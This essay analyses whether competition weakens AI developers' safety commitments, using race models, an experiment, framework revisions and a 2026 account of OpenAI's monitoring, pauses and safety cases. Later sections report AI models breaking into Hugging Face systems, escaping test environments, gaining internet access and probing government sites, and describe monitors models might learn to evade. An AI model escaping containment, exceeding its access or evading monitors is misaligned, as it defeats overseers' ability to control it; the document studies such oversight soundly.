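Google DeepMind's *Model cards* and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) show by their dates that both companies were already publishing on launch day in November 2025. California had enacted the duty to publish that September, and although it had not yet taken effect, the companies may have been preparing for it. They may also have been responding to criticism, or have been better organised. OpenAI had not generally been late before, either. It published a system card for o3 in the same month that it declined to write one for GPT-4.1.

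The update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, shows how a dispute can continue under the law. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", and the updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public had used an undisclosed frontier model for seven days. Even if Google's account is right and it had no new model to report on, it still had a large increase in performance to evaluate.

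xAI has changed least. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December 2025, two days before the law's duties began, states that it complies with the Californian law, and an updated version took effect on 30 June 2026. Nine days later the company, by then part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5 without a model card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. California doesn't require a document with that name, so the omission is not proof of a violation. But it repeats what xAI did with Grok 4 a year earlier, when publication was still voluntary.

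## Whether competition causes the weakening

AI developers have rewritten, delayed and broken safety promises while competing hard with one another, but that doesn't show competition was the reason. The reason matters for forecasting the baseline. If developers weaken promises because of their rivals, they will probably cut safety work further as the race intensifies. If they were correcting badly designed promises, the weakening should stop once they finish.

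### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

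A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but cutting precautions can decide it when μ is small.

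Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

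*s* = μ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, making the chance of disaster 50%. Five teams would each choose 0.2, making it 80%.

If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the closeness of the race matters most. The leading team always wins. It sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, which is the highest level that gives the second team no reason to undercut it. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a leader that is 1 point ahead takes every precaution.

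The next table applies the formulas in the paper to six races and gives the chance of disaster in each.

| Teams | *e* | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

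More rivals usually mean more danger, but five teams are safer than two when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability (last two rows). Only weak teams cut their precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model only partly supports the third premise. It compares different races rather than following one over time, so competition would explain a decline in safety only if the race had become closer, more crowded or more bitter. The model also has a single finish line, whereas AI developers sell products throughout the race, see what their rivals do and can respond.

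### When rivals restrain themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that the firms don't control. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when that risk is low. When it is high, racing can't last, and the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

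For example, suppose that racing at full speed raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms could. If racing carries a disaster risk of more than 5% a year, both firms do better by slowing to the pace of safety knowledge. They might still race, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind the other.

Secrecy makes the race more dangerous in this model, unlike in the earlier one. If a firm can hide its newest AI models until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and it has more to gain by breaking a tacit truce. The results differ mainly because these firms meet repeatedly and can respond to each other, so they can use information to check on their rivals. Teams in the earlier model choose their precautions once and can only use information to judge how much they must cut.

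Three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, agreed that competition could push companies to underinvest in safety, but argued that they could avoid this outcome. They treated it as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all were careful but each expects to gain by being less careful itself. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they:

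- trust the others to cooperate
- gain a lot when everyone is careful
- lose little if they are careful and a rival isn't
- gain little by exploiting a careful rival
- lose a lot when everyone is careless

Askell and colleagues pointed out that drug companies also profit from being early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They also doubted that being first is always an advantage. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if they do as well as the leader, nobody has much reason to rush. They therefore presented their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast.

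AI developers meet some of these conditions. They interact repeatedly, so each can punish or reward the others' conduct, and all would suffer in a catastrophe. But trust is low, and the leading companies are closely matched, which raises the reward for exploiting a careful rival. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky thought that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity rather than a warning.

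In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much one company could reduce the risk of catastrophe by holding back alone. In the model, three companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster companies are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If all three race, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one almost stops this research, the others cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. A rule binding all three would lower it to 6%.

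Gan concludes that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But if the numbers were right, that restraint would still reduce the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, a strong reason for the public to want it. The numbers are illustrative, however. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at a 50% share. The main calculations also fix safety research at 5% of computing power, so they cover how competition affects speed but not whether it makes companies cut safety research.

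Adding companies makes the race worse in most of Gan's cases. With three companies, each accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least 0.083. With five, the same formula gives a minimum of 0.163. If companies openly published every discovery, none could get ahead and they would have no incentive to race, though Gan notes that real releases fall well short of this.

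### An experiment with human players

There is little direct evidence that competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

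The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a 90% maximum risk chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict these choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option nearly doubled if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was less robust.

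The opponent's influence resembles the logic of competitor clauses. But every player had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without competition. And the setback harmed only the player who took the risk, while the public would bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI model.

### Developers' stated reasons

When Anthropic withdrew its implied promise to pause in February 2026, it blamed ambiguous capability thresholds, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements that were "very hard to meet unilaterally".

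The ambiguity was worst in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic had implemented the ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost but feared that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

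An Anthropic executive put more weight on competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor added that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

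Karnofsky said the revision mainly corrected design flaws. In his account, the old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models against theft by states. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He also thought the old rules distorted the company's risk assessments, because concluding that a model had crossed a threshold would have such severe consequences for Anthropic that staff were under pressure to conclude that it hadn't.

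These explanations overlap. A company without rivals could have taken years to build protections against states, so doing it alone is impossible partly because the company would fall behind. Competition is therefore part of the reason for weakening that promise, even though Anthropic's list didn't mention it. But even a company without rivals would probably need government help to reach RAND's highest level of security.

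All three accounts come from people at Anthropic, who had an interest in presenting the change as reasonable. But the remark to TIME is fairly good evidence, because a company that promotes itself as unusually careful gains little by admitting that its rivals' conduct affects its promises.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the companies are partly to blame for the pressure they complain about. Briefly's *The trap Anthropic built for itself* summarises an interview in which he said that Anthropic and others had created their predicament by resisting binding regulation for years. According to AIChief's *Anthropic's self-woven snare*, he said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had each broken promises, and that none had actively supported binding safety rules like those in other industries.

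The last claim depends on what counts as "like those in other industries". SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is binding but lets developers choose their own safeguards, whereas aircraft makers and drug companies need approval before they can sell a product. Tegmark's charge is also consistent with the claim that competition weakens commitments, because if companies resisted a law that would have bound all of them, they helped preserve the competition that now makes their promises harder to keep.

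### What each explanation would lead us to expect

For each explanation, the table lists which commitments should weaken, when, and what would happen to safety work without a mandate. The last row covers "normalization of deviance", in which standards slip without anyone deciding to lower them.

| Cause | Which commitments weaken | When | Safety work without a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Those that delay releases or slow development | When the race gets closer | Falls as the race intensifies |
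| Badly specified thresholds | Thresholds and tests, which may also get stricter | After new evidence about risks | Has no clear trend |
| Safeguards that no company can achieve alone | The most demanding | Before they become binding | Stays near what one company can achieve |
| Receding threat of regulation | Any made to head off a law, including cheap ones | When legislators lose interest | Falls if the bill fails |
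| Fear of legal liability | Specific ones that a regulator could enforce | Around the time a law takes effect | Doesn't change |
| Normalization of deviance | Routine precautions that seem unnecessary | After releases without visible harm | Falls gradually |

The cause of the weakening therefore affects what a mandate would cost. If a developer makes a promise vaguer because a law would punish breaking it, the law has caused the change. An analyst who included that change in the baseline would wrongly assume it would have happened without the law.

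If developers do safety work partly to persuade legislators that no law is needed, they may do less of it once a bill has failed, even if competition stays the same. What they do now would then be a poor guide to what they would do without a mandate.

### Comparing the explanations with the record

Competition best explains why four leading developers weakened or dropped their promises to pause, because a pause is among the promises that would most set a developer back in a close race. Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote competitor clauses, which explicitly make rivals' conduct a factor in some safeguards.

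Competition explains many other changes less well. Microsoft halved how often it reviews its framework, which could hardly have sped up its product releases. Google DeepMind faces the same competitors as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet in Zhu's count it strengthened or added more promises than it weakened. Anthropic and OpenAI did the reverse, perhaps because they felt more competitive pressure or because they had promised more than they could deliver.

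The timing of the revisions doesn't show whether competition caused them either. Leading developers release models so often that almost any revision will fall shortly after a rival's launch, whether or not the launch prompted it. OpenAI and Google, for example, had both released new models in the three weeks before Anthropic withdrew its implied pause. A useful test would compare periods when the race was closer with periods when one company was clearly ahead.

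Learning explains some changes to thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's new one for cyberattacks. But if developers were only correcting random mistakes, they should have strengthened about as many promises as they weakened. In Zhu's count, changes that weakened, removed or relocated existing promises outnumbered those that strengthened them by three to one. Learning could produce that imbalance only if the early promises were systematically too ambitious, which is roughly what Anthropic says about its own. Even then, an ambiguous test is a reason to improve the test or take precautions, and doesn't by itself explain why a company would stop promising to pause.

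Anthropic's treatment of security fits the idea that it could not achieve some safeguards. The company kept the protections it had already built and turned stronger ones into recommendations for the industry. But it also dropped its promise to write an "affirmative case" about models that automate research, which it could have done alone.

The political explanation is harder to test because the threat of regulation moved in two directions. Anthropic complained of slow federal progress, but California, New York and the European Union were all adopting rules for frontier developers in 2025. Anthropic was also disappointed that governments hadn't required strong safeguards of everyone, which is different from no longer fearing a law. That is closer to a competition explanation, since a general requirement would have protected Anthropic from less careful rivals.

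Fear of liability is a plausible cause of the weakening. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, as Gallagher notes, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a few ambiguous words led to an accusation of breaking the law. Anthropic's promises on security audits became vaguer when it moved them to its legal compliance document. But OpenAI's competitor clause predates SB 53 by five months, and Zhu found that the share of changes that weakened commitments was slightly lower after the law took effect.

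Competition is therefore a probable cause of the retreat on pauses, sometimes through its effect on which safeguards a company could afford. The evidence that it has caused developers to cut their everyday testing is much weaker. A more direct test would sort the changes by how much each promise would disadvantage a developer in a close race, but no published study has done this. If competition is the main cause, the promises that would disadvantage developers most should have weakened most.

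Developers also sometimes slow down when competition should push them to hurry. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief executive had already said the company held back its Mythos model for four months. These delays are evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but not against every race model. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a comfortable lead can take more precautions, so the delays would be evidence against that model only if Anthropic's lead was small.

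### Evidence from older industries

The American chemical industry set up Responsible Care to regulate itself, and nuclear plant operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider INPO more successful. They suggest this may be because INPO has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful penalties, while Responsible Care has no such arrangement. They cite King and Lenox's 2000 study of Responsible Care on the difficulty of self-regulation and the possible need for sanctions.

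Early AI safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care more than INPO, because each company wrote its own and nobody could penalise it for falling short. The comparison is a reason to doubt that such promises will hold without enforcement, but it doesn't show that competition weakens them, because the chemical and nuclear industries differ in many other ways, including how closely the government already supervised them.

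Askell and colleagues add that companies in other industries have sometimes regulated themselves to pre-empt government regulation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 would fit that pattern. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. They signed it the same month Anthropic's chief executive called for slowing AI development, when a law might have seemed more likely. But the signatories also wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time, which suggests that preventing a law was not their only aim. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

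Boeing's 737 MAX is a clearer example of competition weakening safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing responded when Airbus announced the A320neo. Boeing modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one, because this was faster and cheaper and spared airlines expensive simulator training. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data led to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

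Boeing did this in an industry with binding safety rules and a regulator that had to approve the aircraft. But Boeing's employees carried out much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf, and managers at the regulator overruled engineers who raised concerns. The case supports the claim that competition can weaken safety, but it shows that binding rules may not prevent this if companies largely check their own compliance.

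### Standards that slip without a decision

The idea of normalization of deviance comes from studies of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. NASA was also behind schedule, and by the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe. Nobody had decided to lower the standard, and the managers who approved the launch believed it was safe.

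Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers work under similar conditions. Developers are in a hurry, they treat releases without disasters as proof that their tests work, and warnings from safety staff may not reach the people who decide. Outside oversight is also weak. The researchers chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how standards can slip but not how often this leads to disaster.

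To distinguish slipping standards from learning, the researchers propose looking at when companies revise their policies. They expect companies that are learning to revise them after new safety information, and companies whose standards are slipping to revise them after competitive events. They acknowledge that the evidence can't yet settle the matter. Even with better data, their test wouldn't separate gradual slipping from a deliberate response to competition, because both should lead to revisions after competitive events.

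Internal records could distinguish a deliberate cut from gradual slipping, since a deliberate cut leaves a record of the decision and its justification. Anthropic explained its withdrawal of the implied pause at length, so that change was clearly deliberate. Gradual slipping is a more likely explanation for unannounced changes in practice, such as shorter testing periods or a trial that a company ran for one model but not the next. It could lower the baseline as much as a deliberate cut, and outsiders comparing published frameworks would not see it.

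## When safety work grows instead

Developers have also increased their safety work without a law requiring it. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice halted some of its most advanced training, monitored far more of its models' activity and invited outside assessors into the company. Some of this began within weeks of June, so even a short-term forecast made that month needed to allow for growth in voluntary safety work.

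### OpenAI's measures from August to November 2026

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI was already monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not the model that escaped the test environment. OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

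On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that Astra had played no part in the July break-in. The company's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reported that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI therefore kept a voluntary commitment even though this meant pausing some of its work. Its own staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they could have used the uncertainty in August as a reason to carry on.

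OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, shows how safety work can slow research. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release.

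OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity for every fragment of text it generates, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The most serious alerts go to staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

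OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described it as a fifth of a computing cluster. Both descriptions overstate the amount, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything its computers do. If monitored work took up a quarter of a company's computing power, for example, the monitoring would add only 5% to the total.

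The stronger protections failed a month later, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. According to the fullest account, the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

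OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September, the day of the escape, to 1 October. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The company expected to "hit pause" again. Customers could still use ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The pause therefore delayed future models but did not interrupt income from existing ones.

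During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". Under the guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI was still introducing these rules and expected to keep changing them over the following weeks.

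In November, OpenAI turned to outside organisations to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the participants in this pilot. OpenAI has drawn up protocols for access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with enough access could check whether the monitoring works as OpenAI describes it, which nobody can do by reading a framework.

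Two days later, on 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards as a whole in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company now trains frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. It monitors everything frontier models generate in research and staff use. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before release.

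### What holds OpenAI to these measures

The table separates what OpenAI was doing by late November from what it had only begun or announced.

| Measure | Status | What holds OpenAI to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during development of a Critical model | In force for Astra | Its Preparedness Framework, which it can revise |
| Monitoring of frontier models in research and staff use | In force | Internal rules |
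| Training without internet access, central halt system | In force | Internal rules |
| Safety reviews between research, staff use and release | In force | Internal rules, with oversight by a board committee |
| Safety cases with dissent reports and vetoes | Being introduced in late September | Guidelines that it expects to change |
| Embedded outside assessors | Pilot | Published protocols |
| Rewritten Preparedness Framework | Announced in August | Nothing until it is published |

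OpenAI's internal rules restrict its researchers more than its executives. Under the Preparedness Framework, for instance, leadership "can approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, but a board can approve weaker rules.

OpenAI addresses its legal duties in California and Europe in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The *Frontier Governance Framework* came out before the July break-in, so its original version could not have contained the monitoring rule that OpenAI adopted in August. If OpenAI adds the rule, California can enforce it until OpenAI revises the document again.

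Even where a safety measure is voluntary, SB 53 prohibits OpenAI from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI may stop monitoring its models, for example, as long as it also stops telling the public that it monitors them.

### Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse

OpenAI's measures were only a few months old by December 2026. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop people from using its models to make biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has kept them since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, even though nine months later it withdrew its implied promise to pause.

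In one respect, this is better evidence against a falling baseline than OpenAI's pauses. A model that escapes from a test environment can damage its developer's own systems, so the developer has a selfish reason to contain it. A biological attack would mostly harm people outside the company, yet Anthropic paid for protections against one in a competitive market.

But Anthropic also describes the protections as affordable. A developer that drops a cheap safeguard saves little and would attract a lot of criticism. This case is weaker evidence of what would happen to an expensive safeguard, and Anthropic no longer promises the much stronger security that its old policy implied.

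### Why voluntary safety work increases

Incidents can reveal that a risk is larger than a developer thought, and can make it harder to ignore. After Anthropic found that its own models had broken out of test environments, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, 北京商报 reports. Anthropic also paused non-essential training. The reassignment took engineers away from products that could have helped Anthropic compete.

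Competition can also have a weaker effect after an incident if customers and legislators are watching every developer for the next failure, because a developer that releases first with poor safeguards may then lose more than it gains. This applies only while they keep watching.

Customers and insurers could also raise standards. A bank might refuse to buy a model without an outside assessment, or an insurer might charge less to a developer that monitors its models. Competition would then favour more safety work, because a developer without the assessment would lose the sale. Brookings similarly predicted that buyers and investors would ask for risk assessments.

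There is little sign so far that demands from customers or insurers caused the increases in safety work in 2026. In its August announcement, OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to the July incident, Astra's capabilities and rapid progress in its research, and did not mention such demands. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the monitoring costs directly on to customers, according to eWeek. Customers may still have mattered, since OpenAI has a business to protect, but nobody appears to have measured their influence.

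More capable models need more safeguards even if nothing has gone wrong. Astra triggered OpenAI's strictest requirements because of what it could do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which staff tried out a model built for long tasks and it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added new tests and monitoring before restoring it in a limited form. The August monitoring rule covers every model above a certain level of capability, so it will apply to more of OpenAI's work as the company's models improve.

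### Spending more while protection falls behind

A baseline can forecast either how much a developer would spend on safety without a mandate or how much risk would remain. Both can rise as models improve, because a developer may spend more every year and still not reduce risk as fast as it grows.

In the earlier four-year example, one developer's spending starts at 90 and rises by 20% a year. Suppose its models become more dangerous so quickly that the spending needed to keep risk at its first-year level rises by 50% a year. Both rates are invented.

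| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary spending | 90 | 108 | 129.6 | 155.5 |
| Spending needed to keep risk level | 90 | 135 | 202.5 | 303.8 |
| Share of the need met | 100% | 80% | 64% | 51% |

By the fourth year the developer spends 73% more than at the start but meets only about half of the need. A law that required 100 of safety work each year would still cost it only 10 in total. A law that required it to keep risk at the first-year level would cost nothing at first, but about 248 over the four years. The first law is cheap for this developer but achieves almost nothing, which an analyst who measured only money might not notice.

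Spending can also rise because a company gets bigger. If OpenAI tripled the computing power it used for monitored work and kept monitoring at the same 20% rate, it would spend three times as much on monitoring without watching any model more closely. Conversely, if its engineers found a way to do the same monitoring for 5%, its spending would fall by three quarters without making anyone less safe, so it would be a mistake to count that saving as a weakened commitment.

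A baseline defined by risk is closer to what legislators care about, but nobody knows how to measure risk well. Substitutes include the share of activity a developer monitors, how often testers get past its defences, and how long it takes to stop a model that does something dangerous. OpenAI has improved on these measures. It was not monitoring the model that escaped in July, but its monitoring caught the September escape within 15 minutes. By November, it could stop a research model within 35 seconds of deciding to, not counting the time taken to detect the problem and make the decision.

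These figures don't show that overall risk fell. The September escape happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences, and its models were becoming more capable. OpenAI described that incident as less severe than earlier ones, according to 北京商报, but two incidents are too few to show a trend.

### Whether an increase lasts

The 2026 measures are too recent to show whether safety work stays high after an incident. Over the first three months, at least, OpenAI extended its monitoring. In August the rule covered training and evaluations with tools, as well as any use of Astra with tools. By November it covered everything that frontier models generated in research or staff use.

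The history of the space shuttle is less encouraging. NASA reformed its safety practices after the Challenger disaster in 1986, but the board that investigated the loss of Columbia 17 years later concluded that schedule pressure and tolerance of known faults had returned. AI developers face far more commercial pressure than NASA did.

Some measures will probably last longer than others. A pause is temporary by design. Once a developer has rebuilt its research network to keep models off the internet, most of the work is done, and undoing it would save relatively little. Monitoring uses computing power every day, so a developer can free up capacity at any time by monitoring less. The 20% is therefore a better test of OpenAI's persistence than the pauses were.

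eWeek suggests watching whether OpenAI makes the emergency safeguards permanent in its next Preparedness Framework. More convincing evidence would be that OpenAI still monitored the same share of its work a year or two later, especially after a rival had taken the lead. The embedded assessors could check this if OpenAI lets them stay and publish what they find. An outsider would also need to know whether the detectors still worked on newer models, since a developer could keep every monitor running long after its models had learned to evade them.

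According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause hurt its competitive position and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. The motive to do less therefore survived the incident and could become stronger as the memory of it fades, though this does not mean that OpenAI plans to retreat.

### The cost of a law after an increase

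Suppose a law would require monitoring that costs a developer 100 a year. Before an incident, the developer does no monitoring, so on a fixed baseline the law appears to cost 100 a year. After the incident, the developer monitors voluntarily and the same law appears to cost nothing, even though the developer is still free to stop monitoring.

On a projected baseline, the law's cost depends on how likely the developer is to keep monitoring its models without it. If monitoring costs 100 a year and there is a 70% chance that the developer would still be doing it in a given year, the law's expected cost in that year is 30. The law's expected benefit is likewise only 30% of the protection that monitoring provides.

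Legislators are most likely to act soon after an incident, when developers have just raised their standards and a law looks least expensive. Developers that have already paid for better safeguards may welcome a law, and OpenAI now asks governments to "enact safety and security requirements" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. But a competitor that had no incident and never began monitoring would still pay the full 100 from the first year.

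## What a developer loses when it can no longer cut safety work

According to the fourth and fifth premises, a developer loses something valuable when a mandate takes away its freedom to cut safety work later, and it loses more in a closer race. Both premises hold if the law binds only that developer, but they can fail if it also binds rivals, because the law then protects the developer from their cuts.

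### The value of deciding later

Economists call the value of being free to cut safety work later option value. *Investment under uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) gives the standard account, which concerns investments that a firm can postpone but can't undo. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to wait for information that might have changed its decision.

Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300, which is $1,100 of expected revenue in today's money minus the $800. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The option to wait is therefore worth $86,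 and a firm that builds today should count the loss of that option as a cost.

The freedom to wait is worth more when the future is less certain. If next year's price were either $180 or $20, the average would still be $100 and building now would still be worth $300. But waiting would be worth $536, so the freedom to do so would be worth $236. If the price were either $120 or $80, the factory would pay for itself in both cases and the firm would gain nothing by waiting.

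A developer facing a mandate is in a similar position, except that it is already doing the work and wants to keep the freedom to stop. An option has value only if the decision is hard to reverse and the firm could otherwise have made it later. Developers can clearly decide later under voluntary commitments, which they often rewrite. But a law can be partly reversed, because legislators can amend or repeal it. A developer that expects them to relax the law in a close race loses less when they pass it.

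### A price for the option to cut

Suppose that cutting safety work saves a developer 20 in a calm market, mostly in staff time and computing power. In an intense race it saves 80, because an earlier release also wins customers. Either way, cutting costs the developer 40 in expected liability and lost reputation. The developer therefore cuts only in a race, and gains 40 when it does. If the probability of a race is *p*, the option to cut is worth

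*p* × (80 − 40) = 40*p*

The option is worth 10 if the probability is 25%, and 30 if it is 75%. A mandate that forbids cutting safety work takes that value from the developer in advance, whether or not the race comes. These numbers are invented, but they show what the fourth and fifth premises depend on.

Much of this loss has little to do with flexibility. The next table compares a developer that can wait to see whether there is a race with one that must decide now. If the probability of a race is *p*, deciding now to cut safety work is worth 60*p* − 20 on average, so cutting is better than keeping the work when *p* is above one third.

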